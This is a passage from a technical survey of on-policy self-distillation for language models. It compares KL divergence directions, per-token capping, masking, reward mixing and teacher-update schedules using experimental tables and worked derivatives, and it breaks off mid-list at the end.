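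Short rollouts seem to be enough for OPSD on mathematics. Zhao and colleagues found no consistent gain from raising the rollout limit to 4,096 tokens, and *Are Full Rollouts Necessary for On-Policy Distillation?* (2026) argues that late tokens require more computation but add little useful signal. After a long prefix, the teacher can predict the next token about as well from the student's text as from the solution, so the teacher and student mostly agree.

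The advantage largely disappears for agents, which often have to finish a task before anyone can tell whether they succeeded. *More Methods, Better Agents?* (2026) compared ten alternatives with GRPO in twelve settings, and the alternative needed more training time in 112 of the 120 comparisons. On household tasks, one self-distillation method reached 68.1% after 100 steps, against 58.1% for GRPO, but it reached only 37.6% when given the same training time as GRPO. Comparisons at equal numbers of steps can therefore favour a method that takes longer per step.

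### Distilling system prompts and lessons

Ye and colleagues compared on-policy and off-policy training for contexts that stay the same from question to question. Their method, on-policy context distillation (OPCD), minimises the reverse KL between the student and a frozen teacher on the student's own responses, counting only the 256 tokens to which the student assigns the highest probability. The off-policy baseline minimises the forward KL on text generated by the teacher.

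Their first contexts were system prompts, the standing instructions that developers put before a conversation. One prompt was for answering medical multiple-choice questions, and the other for judging whether a statement breaks safety standards. Each test had 500 questions.

| Task and model | Untrained (%) | Prompt in context (%) | Off-policy (%) | OPCD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 | 72.2 | 75.2 | 76.7 |
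| Medical, Llama 3.2 3B | 59.4 | 66.4 | 71.0 | 76.3 |
| Medical, Qwen2.5 7B | 46.4 | 52.6 | 58.5 | 62.3 |
| Safety, Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7 | 75.3 | 77.2 | 79.6 |
| Safety, Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7 | 69.5 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1 | 72.7 | 77.0 | 78.1 |

OPCD did better in five of the six cases. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so the overall pattern is more convincing than most of the individual gaps. Both methods also beat the teacher, which is the model with the prompt in its context. A perfect copy of the teacher would only have equalled it, so some of the improvement must have come from something other than reproducing the prompt's effect, such as training on many questions of the same type.

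The second kind of context was a list of lessons. A model solved 30 problems without seeing the correct answers and wrote general advice after each one, for example that modular arithmetic often reveals repeating patterns. The combined list then went into the teacher's prompt. Adding the lessons to the prompt raised accuracy on mathematics from 75.1% to 77.4%, while adding raw solutions lowered it to 70.5%.

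With three randomly chosen lists, Qwen3-8B averaged 78.5% on mathematics after off-policy distillation and 79.7% after OPCD. On Frozen Lake, a small navigation game, Qwen3-1.7B rose from 6.3% to 22.9% with off-policy distillation and to 26.5% with OPCD, but the results varied by several points between lists. Ye and colleagues also picked the checkpoints with the highest test accuracy, which inflates the scores of both methods.

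OPCD also seemed to preserve other abilities better. After a 3-billion-parameter student learned the safety prompt from a 7-billion-parameter teacher with OPCD, it scored about the same on the medical test as before. The off-policy student scored about four points lower. But in all these experiments, the two methods differ in both the direction of the KL and the source of the text, and either difference could explain the results.

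### Learning new skills without forgetting old ones

A model that learns a new skill often gets worse at other tasks, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, tried to reduce it with self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). The teacher sees an expert's answer to the current question, and the student trains on its own responses. The teacher's weights slowly follow the student's.

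The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on three skills separately and compared SDFT with ordinary fine-tuning on the expert answers. They also tried a repair stage after fine-tuning, in which the model learns from its original version on general prompts. "Old" is the average score on six general benchmarks.

| Training | Chemistry: new / old | Tool use: new / old | Medicine: new / old |
|---|---|---|---|
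| None | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

Models trained with SDFT learned more of each new skill than fine-tuned models, and their average score on the old benchmarks fell by at most one point. Some individual scores fell further. After the chemistry training, the score for following precise instructions dropped from 74.3 to 66.8, though fine-tuning lowered it to 35.3. When one model learned the three skills in sequence, SDFT preserved the earlier skills, whereas fine-tuning damaged them.

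On-policy text may not be the only reason SDFT causes less forgetting. Fine-tuning trains the student on answers from other sources (GPT-4o wrote the chemistry answers), while SDFT uses a copy of the same model as its teacher. On the tool-use task, this teacher's predictions were 0.68 nats from the original model's, while the fine-tuned model's were 1.26 nats away. A student trained on text written by this teacher might therefore also have forgotten less than the fine-tuned model.

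Shenfeld and colleagues used the same teacher to train students on tool use with two kinds of off-policy distillation. These students learned the skill better than one fine-tuned on the expert answers, but not as well as the on-policy student. Of the experiments covered here, this one gives the most direct evidence that training on the student's own text helps, though it covers only one task and doesn't measure forgetting.

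SDFT took about four times as long as fine-tuning and used 2.5 times the computation. It also needs a model that can make good use of an example in its prompt. On chemistry, SDFT scored lower than fine-tuning with a 3-billion-parameter model, but four points higher with 7 billion parameters and seven points higher with 14 billion.

### Behaviour the student never produces

On-policy training has a weakness when the student must learn behaviour that it never shows. For example, in *EDGE-OPD*, Lazaridis, Bates and colleagues (2026) tried to train a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model to call itself "EdgeRunner AI". Only the teacher's prompt contained a paragraph with this name. After OPSD, the student never gave the new name in reply to questions such as "Who are you?"

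The loss helps explain this, because these runs compared the two copies only on tokens the student had sampled. If the student writes "I am Nemotron", the teacher can lower the probability of "Nemotron", but the text contains no "EdgeRunner" for it to reinforce. The student may then switch to another familiar reply, such as "an AI assistant".

Comparing whole distributions would help under the forward KL but hardly under the reverse KL. Suppose each name is one token, and the student gives the new name a probability of one in a million and "Nemotron" nearly all the rest, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. Under the forward KL, the derivative for the new name's logit is about −0.9, a strong push upwards. Under the reverse KL it is about −0.000016, because the derivative is scaled by the student's own probability for that name. OPCD would probably drop the name, since it counts only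 the student's 256 most likely tokens, and OPSD's usual cap would remove the push from the forward KL.

A student can therefore learn something it never writes, if the loss covers the missing token. This may have happened with SDFT, which Shenfeld and colleagues used to teach a model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. The model answered none of the questions correctly before SDFT. Afterwards it answered 89% of them with every detail right, compared with 80% after fine-tuning. They report that the forward KL worked best. Lazaridis and colleagues did not test the forward KL, so their result doesn't show that on-policy training with a different loss would have failed.

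Lazaridis and colleagues solved this by having the student write half of the rollouts with the paragraph in its prompt. They then removed the paragraph and scored the student's predictions on those responses as usual. They call these guided rollouts and still regard them as on-policy, because the current student writes them. But a student that has the context is in the teacher's position, so the method mixes the second and third sources of text.

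All the guided versions learned the name. At their best checkpoints, they used it in 52% to 67% of replies to direct questions about identity. The full method, EDGE-OPD, also restricts training to tokens that the paragraph made more likely, but this was not necessary, since guided rollouts with ordinary OPSD scored highest. Guiding one rollout in eight was enough to teach the name. Guiding all of them did not improve naming further and lowered mathematics scores. These results come from one small model, and several come from a single training run.

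Guided rollouts did not bring the same benefit in mathematics. When the context was a worked line of reasoning, the model trained with guided OPSD scored 46.7% on a competition where the untrained model scored 53.1%, a difference of about two problems out of 30. This may be because reasoning written with the solution in view depends on steps that the student cannot yet find alone, whereas a name can be used unchanged in every conversation.

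Another approach uses the teacher's text only at the start. *SG-OPD* (2026) has the teacher answer a small share of the problems, keeps the answers that a checker accepts, and gradually reduces their weight as the student improves. This should help most when the student's early attempts are nearly all wrong. It may also suit larger changes in behaviour, which are difficult with on-policy text alone. For example, Shenfeld and colleagues struggled to get a model that answers directly to write out its reasoning.

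## Choosing the divergence and weighting the tokens

After choosing the teacher's context and the text to score, developers have to combine thousands of pairs of teacher and student distributions into a single loss. The divergence determines how strongly each difference between the two distributions changes the student's weights, and the weighting sets how much each position and each token in the vocabulary counts towards the total.

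### How hard each divergence pushes

Let p be the student's distribution and q the teacher's, which training treats here as a constant. The derivatives with respect to the student's logit for a token v are

Forward KL: p(v) − q(v)

Reverse KL: p(v) · ( ln( p(v)/q(v) ) − KL(p‖q) )

As in the earlier examples, a negative derivative means that training raises the logit. The forward KL's derivative is the student's probability for the token minus the teacher's. The reverse KL's derivative is scaled by the student's probability, which is why the reverse KL would hardly have taught the Nemotron model its new name.

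Suppose there are only two possible tokens, A and B. The teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.001. KL(p‖q) is then 2.29, and the derivatives for A are

Forward KL: 0.001 − 0.9 = −0.899

Reverse KL: 0.001 · (−6.80 − 2.29) = −0.009

The forward KL pushes about a hundred times as hard. The table shows how this changes with the student's starting point.

| Student's probability for A | Derivative, forward KL | Derivative, reverse KL |
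|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.899 | −0.009 |
| 0.01 | −0.890 | −0.067 |
| 0.1 | −0.800 | −0.396 |
| 0.5 | −0.400 | −0.549 |
| 0.8 | −0.100 | −0.130 |

Most optimisers rescale gradients, so their relative sizes across positions matter more than their absolute sizes. Under the reverse KL, the gradient at a position where the student gives A a probability of 0.5 is about sixty times as large as at one where it gives 0.001. Training therefore mostly reinforces tokens the student already produces some of the time, and does little to teach it tokens it almost never produces.

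The reverse KL works better when the student gives some probability to a token that the teacher almost rules out. If the student gives such a token a probability of 0.01 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the derivative is 0.01 under the forward KL and 0.09 under the reverse KL. The reverse KL thus removes unlikely mistakes faster, which is useful in long answers, where small chances of a mistake add up.

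### Jensen-Shannon mixtures

Some methods use a generalised Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares both copies with a mixture of the two. For a weight β between 0 and 1,

m = β·q + (1 − β)·p

JSD = β·KL(q‖m) + (1 − β)·KL(p‖m)

With β = 0.5, the divergence at each position is at most ln 2, or 0.693 nats, so no single position can dominate the loss. Robert and Qader report that in early experiments on distillation from a larger model, the student's answers were between those from forward and reverse KL in how varied they were.

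For tokens that the student hardly considers, however, the equal mixture is not a compromise. Its derivative is

(1 − β) · p(v) · ( ln( p(v)/m(v) ) − KL(p‖m) )

which again contains the student's own probability. In the example above it comes to −0.003, weaker even than the reverse KL. Simply adding the forward and reverse KL with equal weights would give −0.45 and keep most of the forward KL's push.

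### Experiments on the direction

Zhao and colleagues chose the forward KL for OPSD after comparing three divergences on Qwen3-1.7B. The untrained model scored 36.7% on AIME 2025, a competition with 30 problems.

| Divergence | Step 50 (%) | Step 100 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| Reverse KL | 37.5 | 35.0 |
| Jensen-Shannon, β = 0.5 | 36.9 | 39.0 |

The forward KL's lead over the reverse KL is about two problems out of 30. All three runs capped each vocabulary term, which changes each objective differently, so the experiment compares three capped losses, not the divergences themselves.

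Li, Xue and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven models, using the same thinking mode for teacher and student. The table shows the change in average accuracy, in percentage points, after 100 steps.

| Model | Forward KL | Jensen-Shannon | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +1.3 | −2.7 | −7.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.4 | −5.7 | −30.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | −9.6 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | −4.7 | −1.4 | −1.1 |
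| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +1.3 | −2.3 | +3.0 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | −0.4 | −1.1 | −1.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | −11.3 | −3.0 | −5.4 |

The forward KL did best for three models, the reverse KL for three and the mixture for one. Only three of the 21 runs improved on the untrained model. Zhao and colleagues' result holds for the model they tested but not for most of the others. The reverse KL also did clearly better in *Learning from the Self-future* (2026), which applies self-distillation to diffusion language models. These models fill in many tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

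The choice of divergence affects the student's entropy more predictably than its accuracy. In *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, the forward KL raised the student's entropy and the reverse KL lowered it for all three teachers, with both on-policy and off-policy text. On-policy text raised entropy slightly, but the choice of divergence had two to three times as much influence.

In theory, the reverse KL suits on-policy training, as in Ye and colleagues' OPCD, because its token-level terms then add up to a divergence between distributions over complete answers.

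Accounts of SDFT disagree about which direction of the KL divergence it uses. Shenfeld and colleagues derive the method from the reverse KL, so some later papers list it as a reverse-KL method. But Shenfeld and colleagues also report that the forward KL worked best in practice. Their appendix is slightly unclear on this point, because it gives a reverse-KL formula for the gradient used in the main experiments. SDFT is probably best described as a method derived from the reverse KL that works best with a forward-KL loss.

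### The rubric study

In *Rubrics as Privileged Information for Open-Ended Generation*, Bablani, Gupta and Chen (2026) tested both directions on questions with many good answers. They used HealthBench, a set of health conversations for which physicians wrote grading criteria. The teacher saw the criteria for the current conversation, such as "ask which ear drops the patient has", and the student saw only the conversation. GPT-4.1 then graded the student's answers to new questions.

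The researchers trained three models in two ways. One was full fine-tuning with a teacher whose weights slowly followed the student's. The other used a frozen teacher and LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They used IFEval, a test of following precise instructions such as a word limit, to check whether training damaged other skills.

| Model and training | HealthBench, forward (%) | HealthBench, reverse (%) | IFEval change, forward | IFEval change, reverse |
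|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, LoRA | 21.5 | 20.3 | −4.6 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, full | 21.2 | 20.5 | −3.8 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, LoRA | 32.4 | 32.5 | −4.1 | −3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full | 34.7 | 33.9 | −3.4 | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 19.7 | 20.4 | +1.4 | −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 19.6 | 21.3 | 0.0 | −1.0 |

The untrained models scored 16.9%, 26.9% and 14.1% on HealthBench. Training improved every model, and the scores with forward and reverse KL differed by less than two points. On IFEval, the forward KL did worse than the reverse KL in all four Qwen comparisons and slightly better in both Llama comparisons. Bablani and colleagues conclude that the direction of the KL matters mainly outside the training domain. They recommend the reverse KL because a model trained with it should adopt the new behaviour selectively and stay closer to the original model.

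The evidence for this is weak. They trained each configuration only once, and scores on three other general tests hardly changed. IFEval has only about 540 prompts, so each score has a standard error of about two points. The direction of the KL may also matter within the domain. When they repeated the study with Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the forward KL scored 1.3 points higher with LoRA and 2.2 points higher with full fine-tuning.

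The teacher's context made a larger difference. With Qwen2.5-7B, the best student scored 21.5% when its teacher saw the rubric and 17.2% when its teacher saw a reference answer. A reinforcement learning baseline that used the rubric as a reward scored 19.3%. Measurements on the untrained model suggest why the reference answer helped so little. It shifted the teacher's predictions by 1.67 nats per token when the text being scored was the reference answer itself, but by only 0.19 nats on the student's own text. The rubric shifted them by about 0.3 nats on both.

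A reference answer mostly favours one wording that the student is unlikely to use. The rubric also had an advantage in this test because HealthBench grades answers by similar criteria. Its benefit depended on who wrote the training text, too. When the student trained on answers the teacher had written, it scored 15.4%, below the untrained model.

### Approximating the full distribution

For a rollout of 1,024 tokens and a vocabulary of 150,000, each copy of the model returns about 154 million probabilities. Storing these takes a lot of memory, and a teacher running on separate hardware also has to send its predictions over a network. Many methods therefore compare only part of each distribution.

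| What the loss compares | What it drops |
|---|---|
| The teacher's k most likely tokens, rescaled to sum to one | Whatever probability the student gives to other tokens |
| The teacher's k most likely tokens, plus one category for the rest | How the rest divides among individual tokens |
| The student's k most likely tokens | Tokens that the teacher favours and the student hardly considers |
| The one token that the student sampled | Both copies' predictions for all other tokens |

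*When Clipping Reverses Correction* (Huang, Li et al., 2026) compares the student and teacher only on the teacher's 128 most likely tokens, rescaling both distributions to sum to one over that set. The loss can therefore be zero even when the student gives 30% of its probability to tokens outside the set, and the logits of those tokens get no gradient. Anthropic's first context distillation avoided this problem by grouping the remaining probability into a single extra category.

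The divergence determines which tokens are safe to drop from the loss. The forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probability, so the teacher's most likely tokens contribute most of the loss. The reverse KL weights them by the student's probability, so OPCD loses little by keeping only the student's 256 most likely tokens. Keeping only those tokens with the forward KL would remove the forward KL's main advantage, which is its strong push towards tokens that the student gives little probability.

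The option that takes the least compute uses only the sampled token y. Training treats ln q(y) − ln p(y) as a reward, so it raises the token's probability if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it if the teacher gives it a lower one. In expectation over tokens sampled from the student, this gives exactly the token-level gradient of the reverse KL at that prefix, but individual samples are noisy.

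In the two-token example, the student writes A once in a thousand samples. That sample pushes A's logit up by 6.8, and each of the other 999 pushes it up by 0.0023. The average is 0.009, as before, but three quarters of it comes from the one sample of A. In a short training run, the student may never write A at such a position.

Zhao and colleagues compared the two approaches on Qwen3-4B, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight attempts was correct. Using the full vocabulary gave 84.1% on AIME 2025 and 60.0% on another competition, while using sampled tokens gave 82.1% and 57.3%. Each difference amounts to less than one problem. The full-vocabulary run probably also used the forward KL, their default, so the two runs may differ in the direction of the KL as well as in the approximation.

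Shenfeld and colleagues kept the reverse KL and tested three ways of estimating its gradient. The full-vocabulary version trained most stably and gave the best results, while the sampled-token version was noisier. Both ignore how an early token changes later prefixes. The third version corrected for this but brought no measurable gain.

### Averaging over responses or positions

OPSD averages the loss within each response and then over the batch, so every response has equal weight. Huang and colleagues average over all positions in the batch together, so every token has equal weight. If a batch has one response of 100 tokens and another of 900, OPSD gives each token in the short response nine times the weight of a token in the long one, while Huang and colleagues' method gives the long response 90% of the total weight.

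The difference is small if most responses reach the same length limit, as they often do in OPSD, but it can be large with long rollouts. If one response has 18,000 tokens, which may happen because it is stuck in a loop, and the other 29 in the batch have 1,000 each, averaging over positions gives the long one 38% of the weight.

Models also learn more from some positions in a response than from others. Li and colleagues trained models on 256 positions from each response, taken from the beginning, from the end, or evenly throughout. Training on the first 256 positions gave the best accuracy and the shortest answers, while training on the last 256 gave the worst accuracy, one point lower than before training.

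### Capping each vocabulary term

Zhao and colleagues added the cap on individual terms because stylistic words dominated the loss. On ten problems, with thinking enabled only for the teacher, the divergence in Qwen3-1.7B averaged 0.85 nats at words such as "wait", "maybe" and "so", but 0.14 at mathematical words and symbols. Their training runs with that model were stable with the cap, but accuracy declined without it. Many later papers copied the cap, usually setting it at 0.05.

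The earlier example with the number 91 showed how such a cap on the forward KL can push the student away from the teacher. Huang and colleagues work out exactly when this happens. Let Q be the teacher's total probability on the tokens whose terms stay below the cap. The derivative becomes

Uncapped tokens: Q·p(v) − q(v)

Capped tokens: Q·p(v)

The second line is always positive, so training lowers the logit of every capped token. These logits should all rise, because a term only reaches the cap if the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. In the example with 91, "No" reaches the cap and Q is 0.10.

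| Next token | Teacher | Student | Derivative, exact | Derivative, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.40 | +0.35 | −0.01 |
| Perhaps | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.05 | −0.04 |

All three signs are reversed. If training on the capped loss continued from here, the student would move towards giving "No" zero probability and splitting its probability evenly between "Yes" and "Perhaps". Its loss would then approach −0.18, lower than the zero it would get by matching the teacher exactly. Training on the capped loss leads the student to the teacher's distribution only if it already gives "No" a probability above 0.85, where the term for "No" stays below the cap.

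Huang and colleagues tested the effect on Qwen3-4B with four pairs of runs, one for each combination of thinking modes. The runs in each pair differed only in whether they used the cap. Without the cap, at most two of the 30 rollouts at any step ended in endless repetition. Over 200 steps, runs with the cap produced 25 to 450 times as many of these loops as runs without it. In one pair, the model kept repeating an arrow symbol where the teacher would have moved on to ordinary text.

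The probabilities inside the repetitions are consistent with the proof. Late in training, the students with the cap assigned only 41% to 70% as much probability to leaving the loop as their teachers did, and most of the tokens that would have ended the loop were over the cap. In the runs without the cap, students and teachers assigned nearly the same probability to leaving it.

Most runs with the cap scored lower on AIME 2025 than the matching runs without it, but none of the eight runs clearly beat the untrained model. Looping doesn't explain every failure, because two runs without the cap scored below the untrained model even though they rarely looped.

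These results seem to contradict the studies in which a cap helped. But OPSD limits rollouts to 1,024 tokens and usually trains for 100 steps, while most of Huang and colleagues' runs allowed 18,432 tokens and all lasted 200 steps. Those longer runs produced almost no loops in their first 25 steps, so a short run may end before the damage appears. The cap may also have no effect at most positions. When Li and colleagues enabled thinking only for the teacher, the divergence in untrained Qwen3-1.7B exceeded 0.05 at only 24% of positions.

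The direction of the KL matters too. *Learning from the Self-future* uses the reverse KL by default and reports that without a cap of 0.05, training collapsed after about 150 steps. If the cap applies to the terms of the reverse KL, it affects tokens to which the student gives too much probability. In the two-token example, B's term reaches the cap, but the remaining term still raises the student's probability for A toward the teacher's 0.9, stopping at about 0.33.

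It is safer to cap the whole divergence at each position, as the rubric study did with a limit of 5.0. A position above the limit then contributes no gradient, instead of one that pushes the student in the wrong direction. The drawback is that the student doesn't learn from the positions where it differs most from the teacher.

### Finding the tokens that matter

At many positions, the teacher and student already agree, so the student has nothing to learn there. Li and colleagues ranked the positions in each rollout by the student's entropy. The top 20% accounted for 57% of the total divergence in instruction-tuned models and 48% in reasoning models. But a large divergence may only reflect a difference in style, so these positions are not necessarily the useful ones.

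Robert and Qader describe how Armandpour and colleagues tried to measure usefulness directly by comparing the distillation gradient at each token with an ideal gradient that would make a correct final answer more likely. The two gradients pointed the same way at roughly half of the tokens. They estimated that training on only those tokens would make the signal ten to fifteen times better. This is an oracle measurement because it requires knowing how each rollout turns out, and no training method has yet achieved such a gain. It measures gradient quality, so it does not predict a similar gain in accuracy.

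Methods that work during training must use a substitute, such as entropy. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses the reverse KL and adds the forward KL at positions where the teacher's entropy is above a threshold. This is meant to make the student match the teacher closely where the teacher is confident, and spread probability over several tokens where the teacher does. According to Robert and Qader, high-entropy positions made up 18.5% of the teacher's tokens but only 6.8% of the student's after ordinary training with the reverse KL. The extra term increases the computation per step by about 4.5%.

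The method may work less well in self-distillation because a teacher that has read the solution can be confident at a step where several approaches are reasonable. Its entropy is then too low to trigger the switch.

Masks remove chosen tokens from the loss. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their student models began answers by referring to a text they had never seen. Masking the first few tokens of each response largely stopped this without reducing accuracy. Li and colleagues tested two more general masks, one that kept only positions where the student was uncertain and another that kept only those where the teacher favoured the student's token. Neither consistently helped across models.

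*VASPO* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) combines a mask with reinforcement learning. A second model, the critic, is given the reference solution and predicts how likely the student is to finish a partial answer correctly. The advantage of a token is the final reward minus this prediction. Where the advantage is positive and the teacher and student differ enough, the teacher's preference scales the update by a factor between 0.8 and 1.2.

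In practice, the mask mostly selects whole correct answers. With the published settings, the two copies count as disagreeing on a token if their log-probabilities for it differ by more than 0.0004. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantage is positive at almost every token of a correct answer and at no token of a wrong one. Robert and Qader, however, report that distillation helps mainly on wrong answers. Wu and colleagues' method still scored higher than reinforcement learning without the teacher or the solution, by 2.6 points with Qwen3-4B and 1.8 with OLMo3-7B. Some of this gain may come from the critic, which also saw the solution.

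### Adding labels or rewards

When the correct next token is known, developers can add a cross-entropy term, the usual loss for training on hard labels. With the forward KL, this simply changes the target. If the cross-entropy has weight w and the KL has weight 1 − w, the derivative is

p(v) − [ (1 − w)·q(v) + w·(1 if v is the label, otherwise 0) ]

In the prime number example, mixing in the label "No" with a weight of 0.2 raises the target for "No" from 0.90 to 0.92. Lopez-Paz and colleagues used this kind of mixture in 2015. It can correct a teacher that is wrong, but it needs a label for each position. Labels are easy to provide for a reference answer but difficult for a student's own rollout, where the right next token depends on what the student has already written.

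Rewards avoid this problem because they only require checking the final answer. Tan and Hong (2026), in *Self-Supervised On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, add a distillation term to GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to each problem. They show the teacher the shortest correct answer and train the student on the beginning of the longest wrong one. The distillation term's weight is proportional to 4s(1 − s), where s is the share of answers that are correct, so it is highest when half the answers are correct and zero when all or none are.

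The method scored higher than GRPO in all nine combinations of three models and three competitions. With Qwen3-8B it averaged 65.6%, 1.6 points above GRPO and 0.8 above OPSD, although it used no reference solutions. OPSD did better overall with the smaller models, whose own correct answers may be less useful to the teacher. Tan and Hong also cap each term of the forward KL at 0.05, so their distillation term could push in the wrong direction at some positions.

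*CEPO* uses two teachers to scale the student's updates rather than to provide a distribution for it to match. The reward determines whether a sampled token's probability is raised or lowered, and the teachers affect by how much. One teacher is given a correct answer and the other a wrong answer from the same batch. If the token is more likely given the correct answer than the wrong one, the update is larger in a successful rollout and smaller in a failed one. This adjustment is at most 25% in either direction at the start of training and fades to zero halfway through.

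On mathematics problems with images, a 2-billion-parameter model averaged 39.7% before training, 35.0% after OPSD, 41.2% after GRPO and 43.4% after CEPO. However, CEPO's learning rate was five times the baselines', so some of its two-point lead over GRPO may come from larger updates.

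## Deciding which branch receives the gradient

When teacher and student share a network, their predictions are two branches of one computation. Both depend on the weights, so training could change the weights through either branch or both. Almost all the methods described so far put a stop-gradient on the teacher's branch, so the software treats the teacher's prediction as a constant and differentiates only the student's.

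### Training without a stop-gradient

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible. The teacher gives A a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.3, so the forward KL is 0.794. For the student's logit for A, the derivative is 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6. If the gradient also reaches the teacher, the derivative with respect to the teacher's logit for a token v is

q(v) · ( ln( q(v)/p(v) ) − KL(q‖p) )

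For A this is 0.9 · (1.099 − 0.794) ≈ 0.27. Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes the student's logit for A up with a strength of 0.6 and the teacher's down with a strength of 0.27. If the teacher and student had separate logits and followed these gradients in small steps, both would end up giving A a probability of about 0.73. The student would learn only part of what the context contributed, and the teacher would lose the rest.

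Under the reverse KL the teacher loses more. The push on its logit is 0.6, nearly as strong as the 0.64 on the student's.

A real network can lower the loss even more easily by learning to ignore the context. The loss is zero whenever the predictions with and without the context match, even if they are wrong, so the model can give A a probability of 0.3 in both cases. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* gives this as the reason for the stop-gradient, which keeps the teacher from moving toward the student's prediction and ignoring the feedback.

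### Shared weights still move the teacher

A stop-gradient applies only within a single training step. If the teacher uses the student's current weights, each update to the student also changes the teacher's next prediction.

In the example, the log-odds of A, ln(p/(1 − p)), are −0.85 for the student and 2.20 for the teacher, so the context adds about 3. If the teacher is frozen, the student stops at a probability of 0.9. If the teacher moves with the student and training raises both log-odds equally, the teacher is at 0.995 by the time the student reaches 0.9, and the student keeps following it towards 1. This is useful if A is the right answer, but if A is only a habit, such as adding one more sentence, training will keep strengthening it.

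Developers can control how closely the teacher follows the student:

| Teacher | How it changes |
|---|---|
| Frozen | It keeps the initial weights. |
| Synchronised | It takes the student's weights after every step. |
| Averaged | After every step, its weights become (1 − α) times their old value plus α times the student's. |
| Refreshed | It copies the student's weights every M steps and stays frozen in between. |
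| Trust-region | Its prediction is a weighted geometric mean of the frozen and synchronised teachers' predictions. |

The averaged teacher uses an exponential moving average, or EMA. With α = 0.01, the initial weights still make up 40% of the average after 90 steps. With α = 0.04, they make up 2% after 100 steps. *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026) derives the trust-region teacher's prediction as the one closest to the current teacher's within a set distance of the initial teacher's. This method also requires running the initial model, and the paper treats the EMA as a way to get a similar effect by averaging weights.

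### SDPO and its four teachers

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* introduces a method called SDPO and compares four of these teachers. The student attempts a programming problem several times. The teacher's prompt then contains a successful attempt or, if there is none, the output from the failed attempt, such as an error message. The teacher scores the student's original attempt token by token.

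On 131 contest problems, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%. GRPO reached 41.2%, and needed four times as many attempts as SDPO to reach that level. Training used a random half of the tests that determine the final score, so these figures don't measure performance on new problems. The table shows the best accuracy within 90 steps, averaged over three runs.

| Teacher | Best accuracy (%) | Standard error |
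|---|---|---|
| Synchronised | 36.1 | 1.6 |
| Frozen | 48.8 | 0.7 |
| Averaged, α = 0.01 | 49.3 | 0.3 |
| Trust-region, α = 0.01 | 50.6 | 0.9 |

The synchronised teacher was clearly worse, and its training eventually diverged. The researchers conclude from the other rows that the teacher improves as the student does, but the evidence for this is weak. The averaged teacher beat the frozen one by only half a point, and the trust-region teacher's lead of 1.8 points is about one and a half standard errors.

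### When to refresh the teacher

Differences between teachers may take more than 90 steps to appear. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice chemistry questions for up to 300 steps. As in SDPO, the teacher sees a successful answer if one of the student's other attempts produced one. The table shows accuracy on 210 test questions. The 100-step results come from separate runs.

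| Teacher | After 100 steps (%) | Best in 300 steps (%) | After 300 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refreshed every 2 steps | 22.5 | – | – |
| Refreshed every 50 steps | 75.5 | 74.4 | 0.0 |
| Averaged, α = 0.04 | 71.3 | 79.8 | 71.3 |
| Frozen | 69.7 | 73.8 | 72.5 |
| Frozen after step 100 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |
| Refreshed only when tests pass | – | 80.9 | 80.6 |

With a synchronised teacher, responses grew so long that the researchers stopped the run at step 16. The log-odds example predicts this kind of runaway habit.

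Guo and colleagues argue that the teacher needs periods in which it doesn't change. To test this, they compared a teacher refreshed every 50 steps with an averaged teacher whose weights were, on average, about as old. The refreshed teacher scored four points higher at step 100, but there was only one run for each teacher, and the gap is little more than the standard error from the choice of questions. Only one refresh, at step 50, could have affected the score by then.

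Refreshing the teacher on a fixed schedule carried a large risk in the longer runs. When the teacher was refreshed every 50 steps, accuracy fell from 74.4% to zero within two steps, at step 189, and the model produced repetitive text. Guo and colleagues trace this to the refresh at step 150, which copied the student when its predictions were unusually uncertain. The run that kept the teacher from step 100 and skipped the later refreshes did not collapse, which supports their explanation. The schedule failed in all three chemistry runs and all three biology runs.

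Their own method refreshes the teacher only if three conditions hold. At least 30 steps must have passed, the average reward must have risen by 0.05 since the last refresh, and the longest recent response must be no more than 3.2 times the average length. In the chemistry run, it refreshed the teacher only at steps 45, 85 and 130, but accuracy still rose from 75.2% to 80.6% in the last 170 steps. Without the reward condition, the model collapsed at step 218.

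This method had the highest final score on all four tasks tested. But over three chemistry runs, its best checkpoints averaged 80.9%, compared with 79.5% for the averaged teacher's, so a developer who kept the best checkpoint would gain little from the extra conditions. The method's main advantage is that the model doesn't get much worse if training goes on too long.

### The claimed trilemma

Yang and colleagues argue that no way of managing the teacher can avoid every problem. According to their "impossibility trilemma", training that matches distributions cannot have all of these properties when teacher and student share weights:

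- The target stays the same from one step to the next.
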